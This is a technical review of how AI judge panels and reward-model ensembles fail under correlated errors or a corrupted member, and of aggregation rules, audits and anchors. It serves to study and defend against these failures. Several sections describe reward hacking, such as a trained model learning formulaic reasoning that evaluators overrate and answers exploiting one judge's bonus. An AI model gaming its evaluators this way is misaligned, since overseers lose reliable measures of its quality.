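Five judges allow a compromise. If the best judge has 40% of the weight and the others have 15% each, the best judge can't win a vote alone but can win with any one other judge. If the best judge is corrupted, though, the vote goes wrong whenever even one sound judge makes the same mistake. To protect against any two corrupted judges, every pair of weights must add up to less than half, which makes the weighted median the same as the ordinary median again.

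Records are more useful for correcting scores before applying the cap. With some answers of known quality, a developer can measure how strict each judge is and subtract the difference, which corrects for judges that use the scale differently. The same answers can reveal a misleading evaluator like the one Tian and colleagues found. If an evaluator's scores are consistently inverted, reversing them would be better than removing the evaluator, because removing one judge from a panel of three leaves no protection against another failure. For Tian and colleagues' evaluator, reversal would make sense only on questions, since its scores on summaries had a slightly positive correlation with quality.

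Acharya and colleagues also suggest correcting judges' scores before taking the geometric median, but they did not test this. Such corrections deal with faults that appear on ordinary items, and the cap limits the damage from other faults, such as C's errors on its chosen topic.

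## Errors that judges share, and checks from outside the panel

A median can fail even when most of the judges are honest, because honest judges often make the same mistakes. When A and B share an error, they outvote C even if C is right.

### Effective votes

Suppose each of J judges makes errors with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error in their average score then has variance

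σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

The average of n independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the panel's effective number of votes:

n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

A panel of J judges has J effective votes if their errors are independent, and one if they always make the same errors. As J grows, the number of effective votes, n, approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors, so adding judges of the same kind can't raise n above that limit.

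*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies this formula to nine models from seven companies. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. With the same correlation, three judges would have 1.68 effective votes, and an unlimited number would have 2.6.

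The majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges had made errors at the same rates but independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, compared with less than 0.1% expected under independence. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous items, since the "correct" label was the one most people chose. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456. Choosing judges from different companies wouldn't have helped much either. Pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies.

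The effective number of votes can still make a panel look safer than it is. Suppose all nine judges in a panel err together on 5% of items, and each errs independently on 10.5% of the rest. Each judge is then right 85% of the time, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.30. If the chance of an error instead varied smoothly from item to item, following a beta distribution with the same average and correlation, all nine would be wrong on only 0.5% of items. Both panels have 2.7 effective votes, even though all nine judges are wrong ten times as often in the first.

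*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that pairwise correlation understates this kind of joint failure, and that the gap widens as the panel grows. In tests of 67 models, the pattern appeared in mathematics and programming but not in multiple-choice questions. A developer who wants to know how often the whole panel fails therefore has to measure it directly on items with known answers.

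### Why the right judge can look unreliable

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a similar set of questions answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak judges with better ones may therefore make a panel less diverse.

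The researchers then used individual models as judges, marking an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly, a weaker model 60% and a stronger one 90%, and each of the three gets right every question that a less accurate one does. Suppose also that any two of them give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss. If the judge marks an answer correct when it matches its own, it would give the weaker model a score of 72% and the stronger one 86%, so a true gap of 30 points would shrink to 14.

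The same thing can happen when a panel estimates its own judges' reliability from how often they agree. Suppose A and B are both wrong on 25% of items, and each is wrong alone on another 5%. C errs independently and is right 90% of the time. A and B then agree on 90% of items, while C agrees with each of them on only 66%. The three-judge formula behind Dawid–Skene gives these estimates:

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Log-odds weight |
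|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 95% | 2.89 |
| B | 70% | 95% | 2.89 |
| C | 90% | 68% | 0.75 |

The panel follows A and B whenever they agree and C only when they split, so it is right 74% of the time, compared with 90% for C alone. Collecting more unlabelled items wouldn't help, because these estimates already assume unlimited data. With weights based on the true accuracies, C would outweigh the other two and the panel would match C's 90%.

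In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Dawid–Skene was right on 70.7% of items, 1.3 points less than a plain majority vote. Weighting the judges by human labels reached only 72.2%. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the majority vote's accuracy by 1.3 points, although Gemini was more accurate than four of the other eight judges. Its errors were closely correlated with those of Claude and GPT-4o, so its vote often reinforced mistakes the panel was already making.

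### What scores alone can't reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. They write judge j's score for an answer as

r_j = q + b_j + e_j

where q is the answer's true quality, b_j is a constant offset for that judge and prompt, and e_j is the judge's error on that answer. Take any function h of the answers that averages zero, add it to the true quality, and subtract it from every judge's error. The score becomes

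r_j = (q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h)

which is the same as before. Every possible pattern of scores therefore fits many different versions of the truth.

Suppose three judges all give a long answer 8 and a short one 4. The long answer may be four points better, or both may deserve a 6, with every judge adding two points for length and taking two off for brevity. Averages, medians and learned weights each give the same result in both cases because their inputs are the same. Telling the cases apart requires either an assumption about how errors behave or an anchor.

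Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal the errors they share, because it depends only on their individual errors. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part with variance C and an individual part with variance U, and all these parts are independent. With J judges, the panel's average has an error variance of C + U/J, while the variance of the judges' scores around their mean is U(J − 1)/J on average. A panel of three judges with C = 4 and U = 0.3 has an error variance of 4.1 and a disagreement of 0.2. Another panel of three with C = 0 and U = 3 disagrees ten times as much, at 2, but has an error variance of only 1.

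Forced consensus can create such errors. If C's scores are wrong and all the judges move to the average, C's error becomes a common-mode error, which every judge shares and no one can detect from the scores.

### Modelling the dependence

One way to make progress without an anchor is to assume something about how judges depend on one another. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* borrows a model from physics that describes how neighbouring magnets influence each other. If judge j's vote v_j is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the probability of a set of votes, given the right answer, is proportional to

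exp( Σ_j h_j v_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk v_j v_k )

The number h_j, which depends on the right answer, sets how readily judge j votes yes. W_jk sets how strongly judges j and k tend to vote yes together. If every W_jk is zero, the judges are independent.

If the W values are the same whether the right answer is yes or no, the best rule is still a weighted vote, although estimating the weights correctly requires allowing for dependence between judges. If the W values differ, agreement between judges is itself evidence about the right answer. For example, the study's ten judges were nearly independent when assessing bad summaries but closely linked when assessing good ones.

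The paper gives an example with three judges, two of which usually vote alike. In one case, those two disagree and the third votes yes. A calculation that uses the correct accuracy for each judge but treats their votes as independent gives a 97% probability that the right answer is yes. The probability falls to 4% when the calculation includes the dependence between judges, because this pattern of votes is 25 times as likely when the right answer is no as when it is yes. The example is extreme, since the two similar judges are usually wrong, but it shows that knowing each judge's accuracy isn't enough to combine their votes correctly.

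The researchers tested the model on whether passages answered questions, whether comments were toxic, and whether summaries were accurate. It learned from the judges' votes, without labels. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts with ten judges.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.4 | 69.5 | 56.1 |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82.0 | 69.4 | 73.7 |
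| Same dependence for both answers | 89.9 | 78.0 | 80.6 |
| Dependence varies with the answer | 91.2 | 79.2 | 80.1 |

These gains of 7 to 10 points over the weighted vote are much larger than any in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, but that study tested only weighted votes and similar methods, which can't use changes in agreement as evidence. The model also needs plenty of data, since with ten judges it has 45 pairs to estimate. The results in the table used 1,000 to 3,000 items.

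The identification limit still applies. The model finds two voting patterns and matches them to the two possible right answers. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the patterns could instead reflect long and short answers. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves that this ambiguity can remain even with unlimited scores from judges that respond only to quality and one irrelevant feature.

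### Editing the answers

Shin and Sala propose changing the irrelevant feature and checking which scores change. A developer might add formatting to an answer or cut repetition while keeping its content the same. Any systematic change in the scores then reflects something other than quality. The simplest edit is to swap the order of two answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), even one of the stronger judges tested reversed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap.

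For each pair of judges, VoirDire multiplies their score changes after an edit and averages the products over all edits. These averages form a table G, which records which judges react to the edits and whether they react together. The method then corrects the judges' scores x for each answer:

corrected x = x − α G x / λ

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of G and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction.

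Suppose extra formatting always raises A's and B's scores by two points and leaves C's unchanged. If the three judges give an answer 8, 6 and 5, a correction with α = 0.5 produces 4.5, 2.5 and 5. The correction preserves the difference between A and B but halves their average. That average may also reflect the answer's quality, so a strong correction can discard some of what the judges got right.

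VoirDire then chooses weights that make the combined scores vary as much as possible between answers and as little as possible in response to the edits. Shin and Sala compared it with other ways of combining 11 or 20 small judges on 12 datasets. On Yelp reviews, VoirDire's average error was 0.51, compared with 0.69 for the next-best method and 1.09 for plain averaging. On human preferences between chatbots, its accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 59.6% for the next-best method and 51.7% for a majority vote. It came first on 11 of the 12 datasets, though its average lead on the yes-or-no and preference tasks was only 2.2 points. It also relied on labelled examples to choose its edits and settings.

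The method needs few edits, and eight of each kind gave most of the improvement on the scoring tasks. Its benefits also carried over to related features. Practising on three other formatting styles gave 72–81% of the benefit of practising on the style used in the test, and also made the panel less sensitive to added references.

However, edits can reveal only the faults they trigger, so VoirDire works better for shared biases that a developer already suspects than for selective corruption.

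### Counting judges by origin

Another approach uses records of where each judgment came from. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a system designed for robots that hand objects to people. Two identical predictions may come from two camera images or from processing one image twice. The predictions alone don't show which, so PACT requires a record of their origins.

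PACT groups outputs that share an origin. For each option, it takes the smallest amount of evidence that any group member gives, then adds these amounts across groups. Suppose A and B are versions of the same model and give the bad answer 8 and 6 units of evidence, while C gives the good answer 7. The bad answer wins 14 to 7 if each judge counts separately, but loses 7 to 6 if A and B form one group.

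In the researchers' tests, making up to eight copies of each output changed none of PACT's 720 decisions. But keeping only the minimum evidence for each answer lets one corrupted judge erase the evidence of everyone in its group. If A gives all its evidence to the good answer and C gives all its evidence to the bad one, a group containing both contributes nothing. Grouping can also discard useful information. In four of twelve tests on handwritten digits, treating copies as separate sources gave more accurate probabilities.

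Few developers have the records this method would need for AI judges, because companies rarely publish their training data in detail. Grouping judges by company is a poor substitute when the most closely related judges come from different companies.

### Anchors with errors of their own

An anchor, such as a human rating, can reveal errors that all the judges share, but only if the anchor is accurate. If a developer measures each judge's error by subtracting a human rating from its score, a rating that is one point too high makes every measured error one point too low. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the anchor with variance τ² adds τ² to the apparent error variance of every judge and to the covariance of every pair. This noise looks exactly like an error that the judges share, and it doesn't change how much they disagree.

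Two anchors can solve this problem. Let z be the panel's true error on an answer, after removing any constant offset, and let η_1 and η_2 be the anchors' errors. The panel's apparent errors are z − η_1 and z − η_2. If all three errors are independent and average zero, the average of the product is

E[(z − η_1)(z − η_2)] = E[z²]

so the anchors' noise cancels out. This works best if the anchors are of different kinds, such as a test run and a human rating. Two language models could easily share an error, and the method would then attribute that error to the panel.

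Afrin and Shihab also tried it on real data, using two reward models from different families as anchors. The two models had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended questions, so at least one of them was a poor measure of quality there. On mathematics, the researchers also combined exact answer-checking with a reward model and tried to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the panel's error variance. With 80 pairs of answers, the estimate was 0.017 and the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. They calculate that a useful guarantee would need roughly 100,000 pairs.

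Human labels contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's agreement with people is not the same as its accuracy. If a judge is right with probability p, people are right with probability h, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

ph + (1 − p)(1 − h)

A judge that agrees with people 82% of the time is therefore right 90% of the time if the people are right 90% of the time. This correction requires knowing the people's accuracy, h, and it fails if the judge makes the same mistakes as the people, because their shared mistakes count as evidence that both are right.

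Human raters may also disagree about what counts as quality. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the ratings of three experts but 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' just as poorly, so the judge wasn't the problem. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they weren't rating at random.

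The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which news article a summary described, and hardly at all on which system had written it. A developer who used these ratings to weight judges would reward them for something other than recognising a good summariser. The experts aren't necessarily right either. They saw one another's scores before their final round of rating, so some of their agreement may come from conformity.

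### Random audits

The simplest use of an anchor is to check a random sample of verdicts. If a judge is wrong on a fraction f of items, n random checks all miss its errors with probability (1 − f)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, a developer needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

For a judge that errs on 2% of items, this gives 149 checks. If the judge is wrong only on a topic that makes up 0.1% of items, the developer needs 2,995 checks, and 149 would have a 14% chance of finding an error. Finding one doesn't prove that the judge is corrupted, because honest judges make mistakes too. To tell corruption from ordinary mistakes, the developer needs enough errors to see what they have in common.

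Checking only the items on which the judges disagree finds more errors per check, but it misses the errors that all the judges share. In the nine-judge study, the majority was wrong on 280 of 1,000 items. A person who checked all 681 items with any disagreement would find about 251 of those errors, or one in every 2.7 checks. The other 29 were among the 319 unanimous verdicts, where one check in 11 would find an error. Most checks should probably go to disputed items, but some have to go to a random sample of the unanimous ones.

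Random audits can also correct for the judges' errors if the developer only needs an average, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. Suppose the panel approves 80% of 10,000 answers, and on a random sample of them, people approve 6 percentage points fewer than the panel does. Subtracting the difference gives an estimate of 74%. The estimate is unbiased no matter how the judges' errors are related, provided the human labels are right.

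*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses a more refined method, in which some items are more likely to be audited than others. Its estimates stayed valid in simulations where every judge's response to quality was reversed on the same 8% of items. Better judges reduced the number of human labels needed, but the estimates' validity depended only on the audits. The method doesn't correct the panel's verdicts on unaudited items, so it helps more with comparing models than with choosing an answer.

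### A small trusted sample

A few trusted ratings can also identify honest raters when most are dishonest. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection but can personally rate only a few. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, and the others may lie and work together.

Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they form a large group with similar ratings. Dishonest raters can form groups too, but if a fraction α of the raters are reliable, at most 1/α separate groups can be that large. If a fifth are reliable, for example, the manager has at most five groups to choose between, and can find one to trust by comparing each group's favourites with a few of their own ratings. In practice, each rater sees only a few items, so the algorithm must first fill in the missing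 ratings by looking for such groups.

The manager's own ratings are essential when fewer than half of the raters are reliable. Without them, dishonest raters could copy the honest ratings but attach them to different items, and the two groups would look equally plausible. This problem is much like the identification limit for judges, and the manager's ratings provide the outside reference needed to resolve it.

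To select a fraction β of the items whose average quality is within ε of the best possible, the manager has to rate about 1/(βε²) items, up to constant and logarithmic factors, and each rater about 1/(βα³ε⁴). Neither number increases with the size of the collection, but halving ε quadruples the manager's work and multiplies each rater's by 16.

This result is of limited use for AI judges because it assumes that reliable raters err independently, which AI judges don't. In a panel of three, every judge could be its own group, so the manager would just be testing each judge on a labelled sample. The guarantee also concerns average quality, and errors confined to one rare topic would barely lower that average.

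### Learning after every verdict

If the developer learns the right answer after every verdict, the weighted majority algorithm has a guarantee that holds for any judges, including corrupted ones whose errors are related. Every judge starts with a weight of 1. The panel picks the answer with more total weight, and the algorithm then halves the weight of each judge that was wrong.

The guarantee follows from the total weight. Whenever the panel is wrong, at least half of the weight was behind the wrong answer. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, a panel of N judges therefore has a total weight of at most N(3/4)^M. If the best judge has made m mistakes, its own weight is (1/2)^m, which can't exceed the total. Solving for M gives

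M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ N)

If the best of three judges makes 20 mistakes, the panel makes at most 52, whatever the other two do. If the panel instead follows one judge picked at random for each item, with probabilities proportional to the weights, its expected number of mistakes can be close to the best judge's when there are many items.

The algorithm can't correct an error that every judge makes, since no set of weights changes a unanimous vote. It also must be given the correct answer after each round. Developers use AI judges mainly because they can't check every answer, so they could update the weights only on audited items, and the guarantee would then cover only those items.

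The guarantee also doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. Suppose that after 100 items, A and B have each made 15 mistakes and C has made none. C's weight is 1, while A and B have a combined weight of 2^−14, or about 0.00006. If C then starts giving wrong verdicts, it can outvote A and B on the next 14 items, even if they are right every time and the developer reports every error. All 14 mistakes are within the bound, but just one of them could approve a dangerous answer.

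## Optimising a model against the combined reward

An audit or a track record shows how a panel scores the answers a model ordinarily writes. But developers also use the combined score to pick the best of many answers, or to train the model that writes them. Both uses favour the highest-scoring answers, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the panel overrates it.

### How selection finds rare errors

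In best-of-K selection, a model writes K answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest combined score. Suppose reward model C overrates some feature, such as a stock closing phrase, that appears in a fraction p of answers. The chance that at least one of the K answers has the feature is

1 − (1 − p)^K

| Share of answers with the feature | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
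| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Best-of-K can return only answers that the original model might have written. Its chance of finding a rare flaw therefore depends on how often the flaw appears and how many answers the model writes (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026).

The panel's past accuracy would give little warning of the corruption. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of one point across answers, and A and B score every answer exactly right. C does too, except that it adds 15 points for a feature that is unrelated to quality and appears in 1% of answers. The feature raises the panel's mean score by 5 points, yet before any selection the mean still has a correlation of 0.895 with quality. When the panel picks the highest-scoring of K = 100 answers, it picks one with the feature for about 63% of prompts.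 The selected answers are about 1.1 points better than average, compared with 2.5 for a sound panel.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that as the number of sampled answers (K) grows, selection becomes more likely to pick one on which the learned and true rewards disagree.

Selection also makes the flaw easier to find if the developer audits the selected answers. To have a 95% chance of seeing the feature at least once, they would need to check 299 ordinary answers but only three selected ones.

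Training can amplify a flaw further, because the model learns to produce the feature. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) start from the known solution to this problem, in which the ideal trained model gives an answer y a probability proportional to

(starting probability of y) × exp( R(y) / β )

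where R is the combined reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If a feature adds B to the combined reward and is otherwise unrelated to it, training multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(B/β). In the example, B is 5. With β = 1, the feature's share rises from 1% to 60%, and with β = 0.5 it rises to 99.6%.

Adding sound reward models to the panel shrinks B. With twelve models, one of them corrupted, B is 1.25 and the feature's share at β = 1 is 3.4%. But dividing β by four brings the share back to 60%, so a larger panel protects a developer only if they don't lower β in response.

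### What each rule does with a bonus

The mean isn't the only way to combine rewards. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared it with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest reward that any model gives. The other is an uncertainty penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the variance between the models:

R = mean − λ × variance

The table applies these rules and the median to the three-judge example, with λ = 0.5. In the first case, C scores the good answer correctly but adds 15 to the bad answer's score. In the second, C scores the bad answer correctly but gives the good one 0. In the third, which uses the original scores, C gives the good answer 0 and the bad answer 10. Each cell shows the good answer's combined score, then the bad answer's.

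| Rule | C promotes the bad answer | C marks down the good answer | C does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.50, 8.50 | 5.00, 3.50 | 5.00, 5.67 |
| Median | 7.50, 4.00 | 7.00, 3.50 | 7.00, 4.00 |
| Minimum | 7.00, 3.00 | 0.00, 3.00 | 0.00, 3.00 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 7.42, −16.58 | −1.33, 3.42 | −1.33, 0.89 |

Only the median picks the good answer every time. Both cautious rules stop C from promoting the bad answer, but they also let C veto the good one.

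A weighted mean adds C's bonus, multiplied by C's weight, to the bad answer's score. With weight w and bonus b, the bad answer scores 3.5 + wb against 7.5 for the good one, so it wins when b is above 4/w. That threshold is 12 with equal weights, 40 if C's weight is 0.1, and only 8 if C has a weight of 0.5 because of its good record. Many reward models have no upper limit on their scores, so a low weight alone doesn't rule out a large enough bonus.

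The median stays between the scores of the two sound models, A and B, but a large bonus from the corrupted model raises it to the higher of those two scores, and training can exploit that. Once every answer has the feature that earns the bonus, the model is in effect trained to maximise the higher of A's and B's scores for each answer.

The harm a veto does depends on which answers C rejects. If C rejects half of the answers at random, best-of-100 becomes best-of-50, and with normally distributed quality the expected quality of the best answer falls only from 2.51 to 2.25 standard deviations above average. If C instead inverts its scores, giving 10 − q to an answer of quality q, the minimum score is highest at q = 5, so the panel would choose mediocre answers over excellent ones.

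Taking the minimum also requires all the models to use the same zero point. Training on pairs of answers determines only the differences between a reward model's scores, so a model that adds 15 points to 1% of answers expresses the same preferences as one that takes 15 points from the other 99%. These two versions affect the minimum very differently, because in the second, C would give the lowest score to nearly every answer without the feature. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) deal with this by adding a small term to the training loss that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

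The uncertainty penalty works differently because it grows with the square of the disagreement. If k − 1 models give an answer the same score and one adds a bonus b, the combined score changes by

b/k − λ(k − 1)b²/k²

With three models and λ = 0.5, a bonus from one model can raise an answer's combined reward by at most 0.25 points, which happens when the bonus is 1.5. A bonus above 3 lowers the combined reward. This protection weakens when reward models share a flaw. If two of the three add the same bonus, the answer can gain up to 1 point. If all three do, the variance doesn't change and the answer gains the whole bonus.

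### Ensembles of imperfect reward models

Most experiments on this problem use reward models that are imperfect but not deliberately corrupted. Acharya and colleagues did corrupt judges' scores, but on a fixed set of answers, with no training or selection for high scores. Jo and Park used corrupted judges to help choose among ten answers, but only for a single question. The studies of optimisation therefore show how the rules handle ordinary flaws, and a corrupted member could change the ranking of the rules.

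Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same preference data, changing only the random seed. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment to label the data, so they could compare the ensemble's scores with the larger model's. In half of their experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. All five models learned from the same reversed labels, so none was deliberately made worse than the others.

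Overoptimisation occurs when the ensemble's reward keeps rising while the larger model's score starts to fall. With clean labels, this did not happen when choosing the best of up to 12,500 answers. With noisy labels, it happened when using the mean reward, but not when using the minimum or the uncertainty penalty. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles also improved the final score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

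Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score. During training on noisy labels, the variance between the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold under the mean and by about 20% under the uncertainty penalty. This suggests that the model trained against the mean had found answers that only some of the five overrated.

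Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results using human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and turned each into five reward models per task. On ordinary answers, the 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, so weights based on accuracy would have been nearly equal. Yet on summaries and helpful dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

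Each ensemble had five members. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-K selection using the mean reward of five models from different pretraining runs beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% when all five shared a pretraining run, and 85.3% for a single reward model. The rule for combining rewards made little difference, though the mean was usually the best or close to it and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

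The ensembles didn't prevent flaws that all five members shared. After training for helpfulness, about half of the model's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data. Training on summary quality doubled the length of summaries, while training on factual accuracy made them shorter and stripped out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers far from the reward models' own training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Their errors then wouldn't show up as disagreement.

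*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) retested the three ensemble rules under reinforcement learning, using four reward models trained with different random seeds. The paper's own method copies parts of one network into several "experts", trains them together, and then averages their parameters into a single reward model. When judged by a larger reward model, this method generally scored higher than any of the ensembles, but its score still peaked and then fell. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the flaws it was meant to detect.

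Fu and Xue didn't corrupt any of the experts. Merging would probably be a poor defence against a corrupted expert, because it mixes that expert's parameters into the final model. The developer would then have no separate scores to compare or take a median of.

### How the error grows with the search

Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how far selection can mislead a panel. Let z be the error in the panel's combined score for an answer. They assume that the average of exp(tz) is at most exp(t²v/2) for every number t. This holds for normally distributed errors with mean zero and variance v. It excludes distributions in which large errors are too common.

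For K answers and any positive t, exp(t × the largest error) can't exceed the sum of exp(tz) over all K answers. That sum averages at most K × exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

expected largest error ≤ (ln K)/t + tv/2

and choosing the best value of t reduces this to

expected largest error ≤ √(2v ln K)

Apart from any constant offset, the panel can overrate the selected answer by at most the largest error. It can also underrate the best of the K answers by up to the same amount, so the expected loss compared with always picking the best answer is at most twice the largest error.

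For a single judge with v = 1, the limit on the largest error is 3.0 points with 100 answers and 4.3 with 10,000, an increase of only 41% for 100 times as many answers. Combining three such judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 lowers v to 0.6 and the limit for 100 answers to 2.4. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would lower the limit only to 1.9.

A rare, large error can break the assumption behind these figures. In the earlier example, C's bonus adds 5 points to the panel's mean on 1% of answers. This error has a variance of only 0.25. Using that as v gives a limit of about 1.5 points for 100 answers, but the panel would overrate the selected answer by about 3.2 points on average. Afrin and Shihab warn that a variance alone doesn't justify the limit. A developer who estimated v from a sample that missed C's bonus would calculate an even lower limit.

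They also compared the plain mean with several other rules on school mathematics problems, including the minimum, an uncertainty penalty, weights based on how the judges' errors were related, and the best single judge. They did not test the median. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five judges scored them. On 120 test problems, no rule clearly differed from the mean in how often it selected a correct answer. The best single judge was 2.5 percentage points worse than the mean, with a 95% interval from 6.7 points worse to 0.8 better. However, the full panel beat the average single judge by 2.8 points.

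This test had little power to distinguish between the rules, because the language model got only 3% of its answers right and 59% of the problems had no correct answer to select. None of the judges was deliberately corrupted, so the result doesn't show that the mean would perform as well as the other rules if one were.

Adding more reward models has limits too. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training against the mean of n reward models, each drawn independently from the same source, approaches the result of training against the source's average reward. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large ensemble therefore removes the harm if the average reward equals true quality, but if the average reward is biased, the trained model inherits that bias however large the ensemble is.

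Their theorem doesn't cover a panel in which one particular member is known to be corrupted, because it assumes that all the reward models are drawn from the same source. But it does show when adding models helps. If a third of all available reward models add 15 points for the same feature, the average bonus stays at 5 points whether the panel has three models or three hundred. If only one available model adds those points, each sound model added to the panel reduces the average bonus. Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't test ensembles experimentally.

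### Training against four evaluators

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base to solve school mathematics problems with judges' verdicts as its only reward. A judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability. When the model judged its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a version trained on the true answers.

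With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to write formulaic reasoning in which it asserted that its answer was the only logical one or just repeated the answer many times.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed versions of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. According to Rentschler and Roberts, the model had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded even when the answer was wrong.

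This result is more worrying than it may seem because the rule averages logarithms. If three evaluators give an answer a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, averaging the logarithms yields a probability of 0.31, whereas the plain average would be 0.75. One very low score can therefore lower the reward a lot, but one high score can't raise it much, because a probability can't exceed 1. The rule already behaved somewhat like taking the minimum, and it still failed because most of the panel shared the same flaws.

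No evaluator was deliberately corrupted, but one was the model being trained, so its judgment could change along with its answers. A corrupted evaluator could do serious damage under this rule by giving correct answers a probability near zero.

A small number of known answers helped more than the extra evaluators did. In further runs, the researchers included the true answer in the self-evaluator's prompt for some problems. Doing this for 10% of problems kept accuracy stable, and even 1% prevented the collapse, with only a slight decline. This works only if the evaluator uses the answer it is given. A corrupted evaluator could ignore it, so a developer who has known answers would do better to compare them with the model's answers directly.

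### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Another approach assumes that the reward is wrong in some unknown way. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from a single imperfect reward and consider every possible true reward that has a correlation of r with it on the starting model's behaviour. They then train the model to do as well as possible under the worst of these. If we measure rewards in standard deviations from the starting model's average, this means maximising

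r P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

P is how much training raises the imperfect reward. D measures how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from the starting model's. For a language model, we calculate D by dividing each answer's new probability by its old one, subtracting one, squaring the result and averaging over the starting model's answers.

The approach could work for a panel if a developer used the panel's combined score as the imperfect reward. In the earlier example, r is 0.895. A model that included C's favoured feature in every answer would raise the panel's score by 4.43 standard deviations, but D would be 99 because only 1% of the original answers had the feature. The objective would then be zero, the same as for the unchanged model, which is correct because the feature doesn't affect quality.

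Unlike a reliability weight, this calculation accounts for how training changes the model's answers. The true improvement is at least as large as the objective, provided that r is correct and the trained model gives only answers that the starting model could have given. But a developer needs an anchor to measure r. The method also penalises any rare kind of answer, including one that is better.

Liu and colleagues tested the new method on five tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy and the training of a language model. In the language-model task, a reward model with 70 million parameters provided the training reward, and one with 8 billion served as the true reward. An ensemble of reward models gave only a limited improvement over the starting model and did worse than the new method under the worst plausible reward. The second comparison favours the new method, which is trained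 to do well on that measure. Each test involved one imperfect reward, and none included a panel with a corrupted member.

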